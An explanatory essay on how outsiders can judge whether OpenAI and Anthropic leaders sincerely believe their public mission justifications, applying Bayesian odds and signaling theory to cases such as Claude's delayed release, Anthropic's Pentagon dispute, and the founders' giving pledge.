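# How to Tell Whether AI Company Leaders Believe Their Mission Justifications

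## What is being tested, and what counts as evidence

Companies that build advanced AI usually state a public purpose alongside their commercial one. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) benefits all of humanity. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says its purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Leaders of both companies cite these purposes to explain decisions that an ordinary business might also make, such as training a larger model or selling shares. A mission justification is a claim that the company must make some commercial or competitive choice to achieve its stated public purpose.

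The same decision often serves both the mission and the business, so an outsider can rarely infer the motive from the decision alone. Other evidence, which varies widely in strength, includes what leaders give up, which pledges they keep, what they write in private, and what they do once a stated reason no longer applies.

### Three common justifications

One justification holds that a company must work at the frontier, meaning on the most capable models in existence, to make AI safe. The standard statement of it is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (8 March 2023), which calls it "necessary to do safety research on 'frontier' AI systems". *Core views* argues that the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that proving large models are dangerous would require large models. It also concedes that such research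 could speed up the technology it is supposed to make safe. No individual signed that text, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the founders' motive in the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) *CEO Speaker Series*. He said they felt they "needed to build this technology" in the right way, and that OpenAI had started out claiming to do that.

The second justification concerns money. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in the autumn of 2025 that a stock-market listing was the "most likely path" for the company. According to O'Brien's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), Altman's reasons were OpenAI's size and its need for vast amounts of capital. OpenAI explicitly linked capital to its mission in a statement on its restructuring, writing that the change would let it "raise the capital required to accomplish our mission".

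The third is the race argument, that if we hold back, someone worse will win. *Two Anthropics*, by Dubach, quotes a premise for it from Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*: "autocracy is simply not a form of government that people can accept" once powerful AI exists. That premise alone does not justify racing. It equally supports export controls on chips, which Anthropic also favours and which do not depend on Anthropic being ahead of anyone. Dubach supplies the missing step in a paraphrase of the company's case. A lab that cares about safety has to compete, because otherwise "the frontier is set by labs that care less", and if it competes well, rivals copy its practices. So "someone worse" may be a foreign autocracy or a careless rival lab, and the two versions call for different evidence. The race argument is in some tension with the 2023 statement, which listed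 competitive races among the things that could lead companies or nations to deploy untrustworthy systems.

### Sincere, rhetorical and motivated

A leader is *sincere* about a justification if the leader believes it and the belief affects what the leader does. A justification is *rhetorical* if the leader offers it for its effect on listeners and would have made the same choice without it. The subject is hard because the second definition depends on a counterfactual. OpenAI might well have filed for a listing even if Altman had no views about AGI and humanity. The company was spending more than it earned, and an analyst quoted by O'Brien saw few other places where it could find the capital. The filing is therefore almost no evidence for or against sincere belief.

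One case falls between the two definitions. A leader may honestly believe the justification even though they would have acted the same way without it. That belief offers little assurance to anyone who has to rely on the leader's promises, because it will not keep the leader to the mission when the mission and profits conflict.

A *motivated belief* is one that a person holds honestly but that is shaped by their interest in its being true. Founders whose wealth and standing depend on building frontier AI have a strong incentive to find the arguments for building it persuasive. In 2023, Anthropic acknowledged that something like this might affect its forecast of rapid progress, writing that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development". In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the statement, the researcher Andy Matuschak argued that this admission fell far short because the statement never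 discusses the incentives of founders, funders or employees, all of whom, he thought, will feel strong pressure to accelerate. He added that a claim to resist such pressure needs an extended defence.

A person can adopt a belief because it is convenient and still hold it sincerely, even making real sacrifices for it. But self-interest casts doubt on whether they would change their mind if the evidence went against it, and the psychology of self-deception is relevant to that question.

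### Belief, truth and conduct

Whether a leader believes a justification, whether it is true, and whether the company acts well are three separate questions. People arguing about AI companies often confuse them.

Researchers don't need to know what Amodei believes to test the claim that some safety methods work only on large models. He may believe it even if it is false, in which case Anthropic would be adding to a danger in good faith. If it is true, a cynic could use it just as well as a believer. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that people in the Silicon Valley bubble "really think" they are working for the good of humanity, which grants their sincerity but leaves open whether they are right.

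A company's conduct doesn't always reflect what its leaders believe. Companies behave well for many reasons, including lawsuits, customers and fear of regulation, and they can behave badly under sincere leaders through haste or poor management. A broken promise is evidence about belief, sometimes strong evidence, but these other explanations also have to be considered.

Leaders affect people through their conduct, and their beliefs matter because they can help observers predict that conduct. The conduct that matters most lies in the future, in situations no contract describes, such as when a model looks dangerous a week before launch and a rival is about to ship. Observers have to predict it from what they can see now.

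### Promises that outsiders cannot enforce

The law is less help in judging leaders' beliefs than the companies' structures might suggest. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Law professor Stavros Gadinis used the sale of Twitter to Elon Musk to explain this legal form to ABC News. He said Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing so high an offer, even if they distrusted Musk, whereas a benefit corporation's directors might have had to weigh other considerations.

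Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. The filing describes a balance between stockholders, the people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, generally elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold, through a separate company, 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, has appointed every director of OpenAI Group PBC since 28 October 2025 and can replace them at any time. The foundation held 26% of the equity when the restructuring closed. OpenAI says this structure lets it raise capital and attract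 talent while keeping the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry.

Outsiders may be able to enforce little of this. Experts told ABC News that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. Its stated purpose is broad and has already changed once. Willison (2026) found that the 2021 certificate of incorporation named the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while later versions name humanity's long-term benefit. The closest reading of OpenAI's obligations comes from a group of critics that includes a former employee. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) notes that Delaware does not require benefit corporations to report publicly on their mission, and that by default only shareholders have recourse if directors disregard it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained more than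 the default from OpenAI. Its directors must consider only the mission on safety and security, and a committee of the Foundation can halt a model's release. But OpenAI's certificate of incorporation omits its promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first and to assist it instead, so the critics argue that the promise does not legally bind the company.

Several groups, including staff, therefore have to judge how far they can trust promises of this kind. OpenAI lists recruitment among the reasons for its structure, and Anthropic's employees receive stock with voting rights only on certain limited matters, so a worker who joined for the mission and begins to have doubts has little formal power beyond leaving.

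Investors have the opposite worry, that the company will put its mission ahead of profit. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq in November 2026, and Revell, in *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (2026), expected index funds to eventually bring them into ordinary retirement accounts. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that benefit-corporation status could lead some investors to discount the stock. That discount makes sense only for investors who expect the leaders, or the Trust, to give up profit for the mission, not for those who think the mission is advertising.

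Regulators must decide how much to leave to voluntary policy. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security, points out that private firms lead much of AI innovation and that their motives may differ from those of the states that host them. Amodei treats credibility as something he has to earn. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he calls for mandatory testing of frontier models and a government power to block their release. He describes these proposals, and the money Anthropic plans to spend supporting them, as "first steps to signal our seriousness".

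### How much a piece of evidence should move an observer

Probability theory has a simple rule for revising a judgement in the light of evidence. It is easiest to apply in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the observer's odds that the leader is sincere before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are what those odds should be afterward. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the leader is sincere, divided by the probability of seeing it if the leader is not. If the ratio is 1, the evidence should not change the odds, however impressive it looks.

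Suppose an observer starts at even odds, 1 to 1. A company announces a safety pledge that will be expensive to honour, and some years later it either keeps or breaks it. The probabilities below are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for AI executives.

| Evidence | If sincere | If not | Likelihood ratio | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announces the pledge | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 9 to 7 (56%) |
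| Keeps the pledge | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 | 7 to 1 (88%) |
| Breaks the pledge | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 1 to 3 (25%) |

The announcement is very weak evidence of sincerity, because most leaders who did not mean it would make it too. It is close to cheap talk, a statement that takes no sacrifice to make, whether or not it is true. Three in ten sincere leaders in this example fail to keep the pledge, for reasons such as a bad year or a change of circumstances, but keeping it is still strong evidence because so few insincere leaders would do so (the 0.1). An act that is hard to fake is called a costly signal. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), a paper on how companies convey good intentions, uses "fakeability" for the difficulty of sending a signal without performing the action it stands for.

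A published safety policy is evidence that a company's leader is sincere only if a sincere leader would be more likely to publish it than an insincere one. People who argue about a company's motives tend to consider only the sincere leader. They reason that a sincere leader would publish a safety policy and the company published one, so its leader is sincere, but they don't estimate how often an insincere leader would have published the same policy.

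The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. A sceptic who starts at 1 to 9 moves only to 1 to 7 after hearing the announcement, then only to even odds after seeing the expensive pledge kept. Two reasonable people can therefore disagree about the same record, but if they accept the same ratios, their odds should change by the same factor.

### Evidence that arrives in bundles

Multiplying the ratios from several pieces of evidence is correct only if the pieces are independent. This means that once an observer assumes the leader is sincere, or assumes the leader is not, learning one piece does not make another more or less likely. Public evidence about companies seldom meets this condition.

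Suppose a chief executive repeats one pledge in ten places, including an essay, a prospectus, testimony and several interviews. Once the executive has settled on the message, the other nine statements will follow whether or not it is sincere, so each of them has a ratio near 1 and the odds should stay close to 9 to 7. Multiplying ten ratios of 9/7 would give about 12, which would absurdly make repeating the pledge stronger evidence than keeping it.

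The correct procedure is to use the first ratio as it stands and calculate the second assuming the first event has already happened. Suppose a company keeps two expensive pledges. Multiplying their separate ratios gives 7 × 7, or 49 to 1. But perhaps both pledges fell due in a year when money was plentiful, so a company that kept one would probably keep the other, with a probability of 0.9 if its leader is sincere and 0.6 if not. The second ratio is then 1.5, which makes the second pledge much weaker evidence than it seemed, and the combined odds are 10.5 to 1.

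OpenAI's restructuring is an example of this problem. Its original proposal, in December 2024, offered no nonprofit control over safety and did not mention the OpenAI Charter, the company's founding statement of principles. The structure it adopted ten months later included both, and a board with a majority of independent directors. Not For Private Gain reports that these were among 20 concessions the two attorneys general extracted before agreeing not to object. On this account, they are not separate signs of commitment, because they all result from the same pressure, which would have worked on an insincere board too. OpenAI describes the same negotiation as nearly a year of constructive dialogue. On either account, the terms are better evidence of what the attorneys general wanted than of what OpenAI's leaders believe.

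One partial remedy is to specify in advance what would count as evidence, which makes it harder to treat any outcome as confirmation. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain listed five indicators for the following year, including an independent chief executive for the nonprofit, full-time staff for its safety committee, and a new nonprofit director with relevant expertise. The attorneys general had already required that a second Foundation director sit outside the company's board within a year, and OpenAI could comply by reassigning an existing director. A second separate director would therefore be weak evidence of sincerity, since an insincere board would also comply. Recruiting an outsider who knew enough about AI safety to say no to a launch would be much stronger evidence, because no one had required it.

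## How a costly signal separates believers from others

Someone judging an AI executive has much the same problem as an employer interviewing a stranger. Applicants know how capable they are, the employer does not, and every applicant has reason to make the same claims. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when a costly signal lets an employer tell applicants apart. His example was education, which in his model does not make workers more productive.

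There are two groups of workers, one worth 1 to the employer and the other worth 2. Getting y units of education costs a less productive worker y, counting time and effort as well as money, and a more productive worker y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else, so a worker will get either exactly y* or none.

- The less productive worker stays away if 1 > 2 − y*, which means y* > 1.
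- The more productive worker studies if 2 − y*/2 > 1, which means y* < 2.

Any education requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly, and the employer's experience with new recruits confirms the rule. The requirement works because education costs more for the people the employer wants to screen out. If it cost both groups the same, they would respond the same way and the employer would learn nothing from a diploma.

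Unequal costs do not guarantee that a signal will work. Spence's model also has stable outcomes in which everyone gets the diploma because going without it would look bad, and the employer learns nothing from it. Published safety policies could become uninformative in the same way if every large AI developer comes to need one to look respectable.

The job applicants in Spence's model enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. AI executives address the same investors, officials and recruits for years, so they have a reputation to protect even when a statement isn't a costly signal. This discourages dishonesty only when someone can later check what they said.

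### What free statements can convey

Talk can carry some information even when lying has no direct penalty. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modeled a sender with private information and a receiver whose response to the sender's message affects them both. The sender divides the possibilities into ranges and reveals only which range contains the truth. Messages become more informative as the two parties' preferences get closer.

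Suppose a company knows how dangerous its model is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely beforehand. A regulator wants precautions to match the danger, while the company wants them 10 points lower. If the regulator took exact figures at face value, the company would understate every one. But the company can credibly send one of two messages, "low" for anything below 70 and "high" for anything above. The regulator then sets precautions at the average danger for that range, 35 for "low" and 85 for "high". A company whose model is at exactly 70 wants precautions of 60, halfway between the two, so it does equally well with either message, and a company on either side of 70 does best by sending the accurate one. If the company wanted precautions 25 points lower, even these two messages would not be credible, and the regulator would learn nothing from them.

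The public wants to believe only sincere leaders, but an insincere leader wants to be believed as much as a sincere one does, so the public and insincere leaders have almost completely opposed preferences about sincerity. A leader's claim to be sincere is therefore almost no evidence if the leader gives nothing up by making it, even when the company's equally easy claims on other subjects are informative.

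### When reputation repays the cost

Spence's reasoning applies to AI companies with a small change. Suppose an act costs c and brings whoever performs it a reputation worth B. A believer also values the act itself at v, because they think it serves the mission, while a pretender values it at zero.

The pretender gains B − c from acting and will refuse if B < c. The believer gains B + v − c and will act if c < B + v. The act separates the two only if both conditions hold:

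B < c < B + v

The believer's v lowers the net cost of the act from c to c − v, which has the same effect as a lower cost of education in Spence's model. The table shows the case where the act costs $200 million and a believer values it at $100 million.

| Reputation gained (B) | Pretender's net gain | Believer's net gain | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | −$150 million | −$50 million | Neither |
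| $150 million | −$50 million | $50 million | Only the believer |
| $250 million | $50 million | $150 million | Both |

If the reputation gained is worth $150 million, only a believer would spend the $200 million. If it is worth $250 million, a pretender would spend the money too, so an observer learns nothing from the spending. The size of a sacrifice is therefore a poor guide to belief unless the observer also knows how much of it the company expects to get back. Spence noticed the same problem with education, which may stop working as a signal if it is too productive relative to its cost. In the first row, even the believer declines to spend, so the lack of a sacrifice does not prove that a leader is pretending.

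The last row assumes that the public keeps rewarding the act in full after pretenders start copying it, but a more sceptical public would reward it less. Suppose half of all leaders are believers, and the $250 million is what a leader would gain from being believed with certainty. Pretenders will then copy the act only until its reward falls to $200 million, which happens when a quarter of them do so. Someone who sees the act should then be 80% confident that the leader is a believer, up from 50% but well below the certainty in the middle row.

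Nobody publishes figures for B, which includes customers won, staff recruited and goodwill among officials, and which probably grows as buyers come to care about safety. How to interpret acts such as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon or its founders' pledges to give money away depends largely on the estimates of c and B. Leaders with a motivated belief in the mission also pass the test, because they value the act too.

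### Four ways to pay

Political scientists adapted the theory to threats between states. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. Leaders can tie their hands, for example by making a public threat that voters will punish them for abandoning. Or they can sink costs by spending money at the outset, for example by mobilising troops. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war.

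Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these two kinds differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether it depends on what the sender does later. The other two combinations of timing and dependence give two more kinds. Instalment costs come in the future whatever the sender does. Reducible costs come at the outset, but the sender can offset them by following through.

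Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, which CSET published in October 2023. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time. The examples below come from their list.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Effect of keeping the promise | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Avoids the cost | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the outset | None | Building a facility for testing models |
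| Instalment costs | Later | None | Keeping account of how data centres use their chips |
| Reducible costs | At the outset | Offsets some of the cost | Investing in models whose workings people can interpret |

A public commitment to test models binds a company only if somebody will punish it for skipping the tests. Such punishment is doubtful even for states. Quek cites a study by Trachtenberg of a dozen great-power crises, which found little evidence that leaders' fear of their own public was crucial in any of them. An AI company can also escape a commitment by rewriting its rules. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), argued that companies need a much higher bar for changing their rules, especially when a particular decision is pending, and must accept "some actual costs" even when a rule has come to look foolish. Mowshowitz still thought that both Anthropic and OpenAI had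 so far made what seemed like good release decisions.

The money a company spends on a testing facility is gone whether or not it later acts on the results. But the facility may also improve the company's products, which would offset some of the cost. CSET also lists licensing and registration requirements as sunk costs. Imposing these requirements can show that a government is serious, but complying with them reveals little about a company's motives.

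Keeping track of chips is a continuing expense, and Quek expects observers to discount instalment costs because the payments lie in the future and the sender may stop making them. A company that promises ten years of monitoring has paid for none of it on the day of the announcement, so it may also need to tie its hands, perhaps with a contract.

Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, costs money now but could make it cheaper to show later that a model is safe. A company that intends to show this gets some of its money back, while one that doesn't has less use for the research. Quek's military example is President Kennedy's evacuation of American families from the Guantanamo naval base during the Cuban missile crisis. The evacuation meant that a war would endanger fewer American civilians, which made the threat of war more believable.

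Quek tested how people react to each mechanism in experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read about a country that threatened war over a piece of territory and incurred a signalling cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6.

| Mechanism | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
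| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A small cost made the threat more credible only when the cost was reducible. For the other three types of cost, the credibility of low-cost and costless threats did not differ significantly. Even high instalment costs did not make the threat significantly more credible than no cost.

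The ratings measure what persuades people, which may differ from what ought to persuade them. In an earlier experiment by Quek, senders with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, so doing so was evidence of resolve, but receivers were just as likely to back down when the sender had not sunk costs. The public can also overlook an informative signal from an AI company or be persuaded by an uninformative one.

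### The delayed release of Claude

*Decoding Intentions* applied the theory to Anthropic's decision in 2022 to hold back an early version of Claude. The company had the model before OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, but did not release it until March 2023. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner judged that this restraint had made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible. They classed the revenue it might lose as an instalment cost, which Anthropic accepted to encourage responsible norms in the industry rather than to win a larger market share later.

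Amodei gave a similar account on a podcast in February 2026. According to NDTV, he said Anthropic had worried that a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build the systems safely. He called the decision "very commercially expensive" and said Anthropic had probably lost the lead in consumer AI because of it. Once a rival had released its own model, the reason for waiting was gone, but he thought the world had probably "gained a few months". Anthropic's *Core views*, published the week before Claude's release, had instead emphasized using the early model for safety research rather than deploying it, which is compatible with Amodei's explanation.

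The cost in the inequality should be the one Anthropic expected in 2022, but Amodei's estimate benefits from hindsight. ChatGPT's success surprised even OpenAI. If Anthropic's leaders expected a chatbot to earn little, they gave up little by waiting, and a pretender could have afforded to wait too. Anthropic may also have had ordinary business reasons to wait. It was founded only the year before, and it might have lacked the computing capacity to serve a mass market, feared embarrassment from an unreliable product, or wanted to hide its progress from competitors. None of these possibilities is established, and Anthropic's forecasts and internal messages from the time would be better evidence than anyone's later account.

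Few outsiders knew about Anthropic's model in 2022, so the company could earn little public credit at the time by holding it back. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* notes that "not all signals are intentional", and an act done without an audience in mind is harder to explain as publicity. The delay is therefore moderate evidence of sincerity. It would be strong evidence if documents showed that Anthropic had expected to lose a great deal.

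Anthropic's restraint could have been sincere even if the delay failed to slow the race. One sceptical theory is that people at OpenAI learned how capable Claude was and developed ChatGPT partly in response. This remains a guess, and a commentator who raised it put its probability at only about 30%.

Anthropic could also end its restraint whenever it chose, which is the weakness Quek identified in instalment costs. The delay also set no clear public rule for later models. After the company released Claude 3 Opus in 2024, people argued over whether it had promised not to push the frontier forward. According to a participant in the discussion of *Anthropic AI made the right call*, Dustin, an early investor, had reportedly said that Amodei made him such a commitment, and others had received a similar impression from senior staff, though nobody could produce quotations. The same participant did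 not think Anthropic had broken its commitments on deployment. Without published wording, outsiders could not settle what the company had promised or punish it for breaking a promise.

Anthropic held back another model in April 2026, this time publicly. *The Deferral Trap*, from CPPPE, a centre at the University of Maryland, recounts that the company judged Claude Mythos Preview too capable at cyberattacks for general release. It published a 244-page document about the model and gave selected technology partners access so that they could strengthen their defences first. The safety reasons for withholding a model may have been stronger than in 2022, but Anthropic also had more opportunity to improve its reputation. By announcing the decision, it publicised both the model's exceptional power and its own restraint. A pretender would have wanted that publicity too, so the decision is weaker evidence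 of motive than a quiet delay at the same expected cost would be.

### Altman's objection to the paper

*Decoding Intentions* was less favorable to OpenAI. The company had published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, which described the model's risks and how OpenAI had tested for them. *Decoding Intentions* argued that the card had done little to establish a wider commitment to safety, because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it.

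Altman reportedly confronted Toner about the paper, which he considered too critical of OpenAI and too complimentary about Anthropic, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Futurism described an email, first reported by the New York Times, in which he wrote that the paper put OpenAI at risk during a Federal Trade Commission investigation and that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight." Toner defended the paper as an academic study of how hard it is for the public to judge the intentions of countries and companies developing AI.

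The quarrel then became a fight over Toner's board seat. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* cites a New Yorker report, based on a source familiar with the events, that Altman set board members against one another to force Toner out. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman instead, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, but he was back within five days.

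The paper at most triggered Altman's dismissal. In May 2024, Toner said that the conflict had reached a crisis after the paper was published, but that the four directors who fired Altman had stopped believing him after years of "innocuous-sounding" explanations (Fortune, 2024). She also thought the press had greatly exaggerated the paper's importance. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

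Altman's reaction suggests that he thought OpenAI's reputation for safety was worth a great deal, which means a large B in the inequality. It doesn't show why he valued that reputation, because a leader who saw the company's safety work as good publicity would have had as much reason to object as one who believed in the work and thought the criticism was unfair and damaging.

### Signals that are easy to fake

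A pretender can often imitate the act for less than the full cost assumed so far. A company might announce a thorough safety test but run a superficial one, or give outside examiners a better-behaved model than the one it sells. If the real act costs $200 million and the imitation $20 million, a pretender who gains a reputation worth $150 million makes a profit of $130 million, so the cost of the real act no longer deters pretenders.

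The risk of exposure can restore the separation. Suppose a company caught faking gains no reputation and loses a further $150 million. A pretender who cares only about the average outcome will then fake only if the chance of exposure is below about 43%.

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* raises the related problem that a measure can lose its meaning once companies know that others use it to judge them. A fairness score may at first reflect careful work but later reflect only efforts to raise the score. The paper does not treat costlier signals as a complete solution, since the costliest may be incompatible with competitive success, and a believer who sent all of them might no longer be running a frontier company.

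Another solution is to make claims checkable. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which people can withhold information but cannot lie about it. An effective audit moves a company's statement closer to the second situation. Once a company can prove a favourable claim at little cost, its silence also becomes informative.

In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage, who previously worked on policy at OpenAI, wanted outsiders to have high confidence that a developer's statements about its risks and precautions are complete and accurate. Brundage gave two reasons why this is hard: the same AI system can serve harmless and harmful purposes, and the information that would reassure outsiders may expose trade secrets, private data or security weaknesses. Volkswagen deceived regulators about emissions even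 though cars are a narrower technology than AI.

Brundage proposed neutral auditors who could confirm a claim without publishing all the evidence behind it, and rewards for whistleblowers modelled on those for reporting financial fraud. Both would make false claims more likely to be exposed. Whistleblowers could reveal deceptions that an auditor might miss, such as a laboratory choosing a misleading model for the audit. Brundage thought no pre-deployment test in the industry had yet come close to his standard.

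He also suggested that governments require companies to disclose certain information, so that no company puts itself at a commercial disadvantage by going first. That would give the public more reason to trust what companies report, but required disclosures, like the concessions that the attorneys general won from OpenAI, would be weak evidence of what leaders believe.

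## What companies and founders have given up

Anthropic, OpenAI and some of the people who run them have turned down revenue, shares or control. How well such a decision distinguishes believers from pretenders depends on who bore the loss, how large they expected it to be, whether they can reverse the decision, and what they gained in return. For instance, a founder can be generous with other shareholders' money, and someone who makes a pledge with no due date may never have to give anything up.

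### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, reports that the company had loosened its usual terms for national security customers. But it kept contractual bans on using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

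In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei argued publicly that mass domestic surveillance using AI is incompatible with democratic values, and that current models are too unreliable to control weapons without human involvement. He did not reject autonomous weapons in principle and offered to help the department make them more reliable. The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use AI for either purpose, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out.

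President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later his department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days. The designation also restricts defence contractors' use of Claude in their Pentagon work, so it threatened far more revenue than the contract was worth.

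The department had relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the results so far conflict. In San Francisco, a federal judge temporarily blocked the government's measures in March. In August, the court found that the measures were retaliation and violated the company's right to free speech (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). In Washington, a panel of the D.C. Circuit appeals court voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the other designation. Judge Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a risk.

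On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On 20 November, with the request still pending, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

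The $200 million contract alone was a small sacrifice, equal to about 1% of Anthropic's $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026. The designation was the larger cost. Amodei's statement shows that the Pentagon had threatened it before he refused, so he knew the risk he was taking. In March Anthropic's finance chief told the San Francisco court that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic had a reason to choose a high estimate, because it had to show serious harm to get an emergency order. In its S-1, the company warns more vaguely of "significant reputational harm" and of customers who may delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts.

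### Whether the refusal paid for itself

Sceptics reply that a stand like this is good for business because it attracts customers and staff, and there is some evidence for that. Within days of the refusal, Claude was the top free app in Apple's US store, and hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting the two limits. A company that rivals' employees admire may find it easier to hire them, which matters because AI companies compete fiercely for researchers.

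A small gain in sales would have been enough. Suppose Anthropic's leaders regarded the contract as lost and saw a one-in-five chance of a blacklisting that would cost another $2 billion. The expected cost, including the contract, would be $600 million, which a rise of less than 4% in sales over the first half of 2026 would have covered. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that the sceptics' explanation is plausible. Anthropic's revenue did grow enormously from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025, but nobody can tell how much of that growth came from the dispute.

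When Anthropic refused, Elon Musk's company xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's wording, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within two days. OpenAI said that its contract ruled out the same two uses and that it would enforce the limits by running the models on its own terms, with its own safety systems and staff. Altman later conceded that the deal had looked opportunistic and sloppy. If refusing had looked profitable beforehand, a rival might have refused too. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic already had a reputation for caution, so it stood to gain more from refusing than xAI or OpenAI did.

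Anthropic had also written the bans into its contracts before the argument with Hegseth began, when they brought it little public credit. Leaders who were only pretending to believe in the bans might still have included them then, since the bans did the company little harm until someone objected. But they would have had a good reason to drop them when the government threatened to blacklist the company. Anthropic's leaders may have hoped for public support, but they could not count on enough to offset a penalty of unknown size. Their refusal to drop the bans is therefore fairly strong evidence that they believe in these two limits. It is weaker evidence that they believe their broader claim that Anthropic needs to build frontier models to make AI safe.

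### Customers with Chinese owners

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in China or other countries where it does not offer Claude. The rule covers foreign subsidiaries, which could previously buy access. Anthropic argued that such companies may have to share data with their home governments and could use Claude's answers to train competing models.

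Amodei later put the cost at several hundred million dollars in revenue, but didn't say over what period. Anthropic's annualised revenue at the time was about $5 billion, so a loss of $300 million a year would have been 6% of it. That is a much larger share than the Pentagon contract represented in 2026, though the estimate is the company's own.

The ban also had commercial benefits. It made it harder for Chinese laboratories to copy Claude's abilities cheaply. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three of them of doing so through thousands of fake accounts. The ban also matched political opinion in Washington, although any goodwill it earned there did not protect the company from Hegseth. Ordinary customers probably paid little attention.

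The ban is a good test of whether a leader believes the race argument. A leader who feared that an autocracy would gain the most powerful AI would not want to supply companies it controls, while one who used the argument only to justify growth would want to keep them as customers. The second leader might also ban them to prevent copying, but could instead have tried to catch the copiers and kept everyone else. Anthropic can reverse the policy by editing its terms, so it bears the cost only as long as it chooses to.

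### The Anthropic founders' pledge

Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares in the company. Amodei set out the pledge in his January 2026 essay, where he argued that people who grow rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic effects. He was worried about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" (quoted in Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*).

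The seven founders hold about 1.69 billion shares, roughly a tenth of the company. The 80% they have pledged is worth $112 billion at the offering price of $83 a share. But *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the S-1 describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time, or to whom.

A founder whose 240 million shares are worth about $20 billion would still have about $4 billion after giving away 80% of them. The gift would hardly affect how the founder lives. The main sacrifice would be the power to decide later what to do with the other $16 billion. The size of that sacrifice depends on the recipient, because a founder who gives shares to a personal foundation keeps much of the say over how the money is spent.

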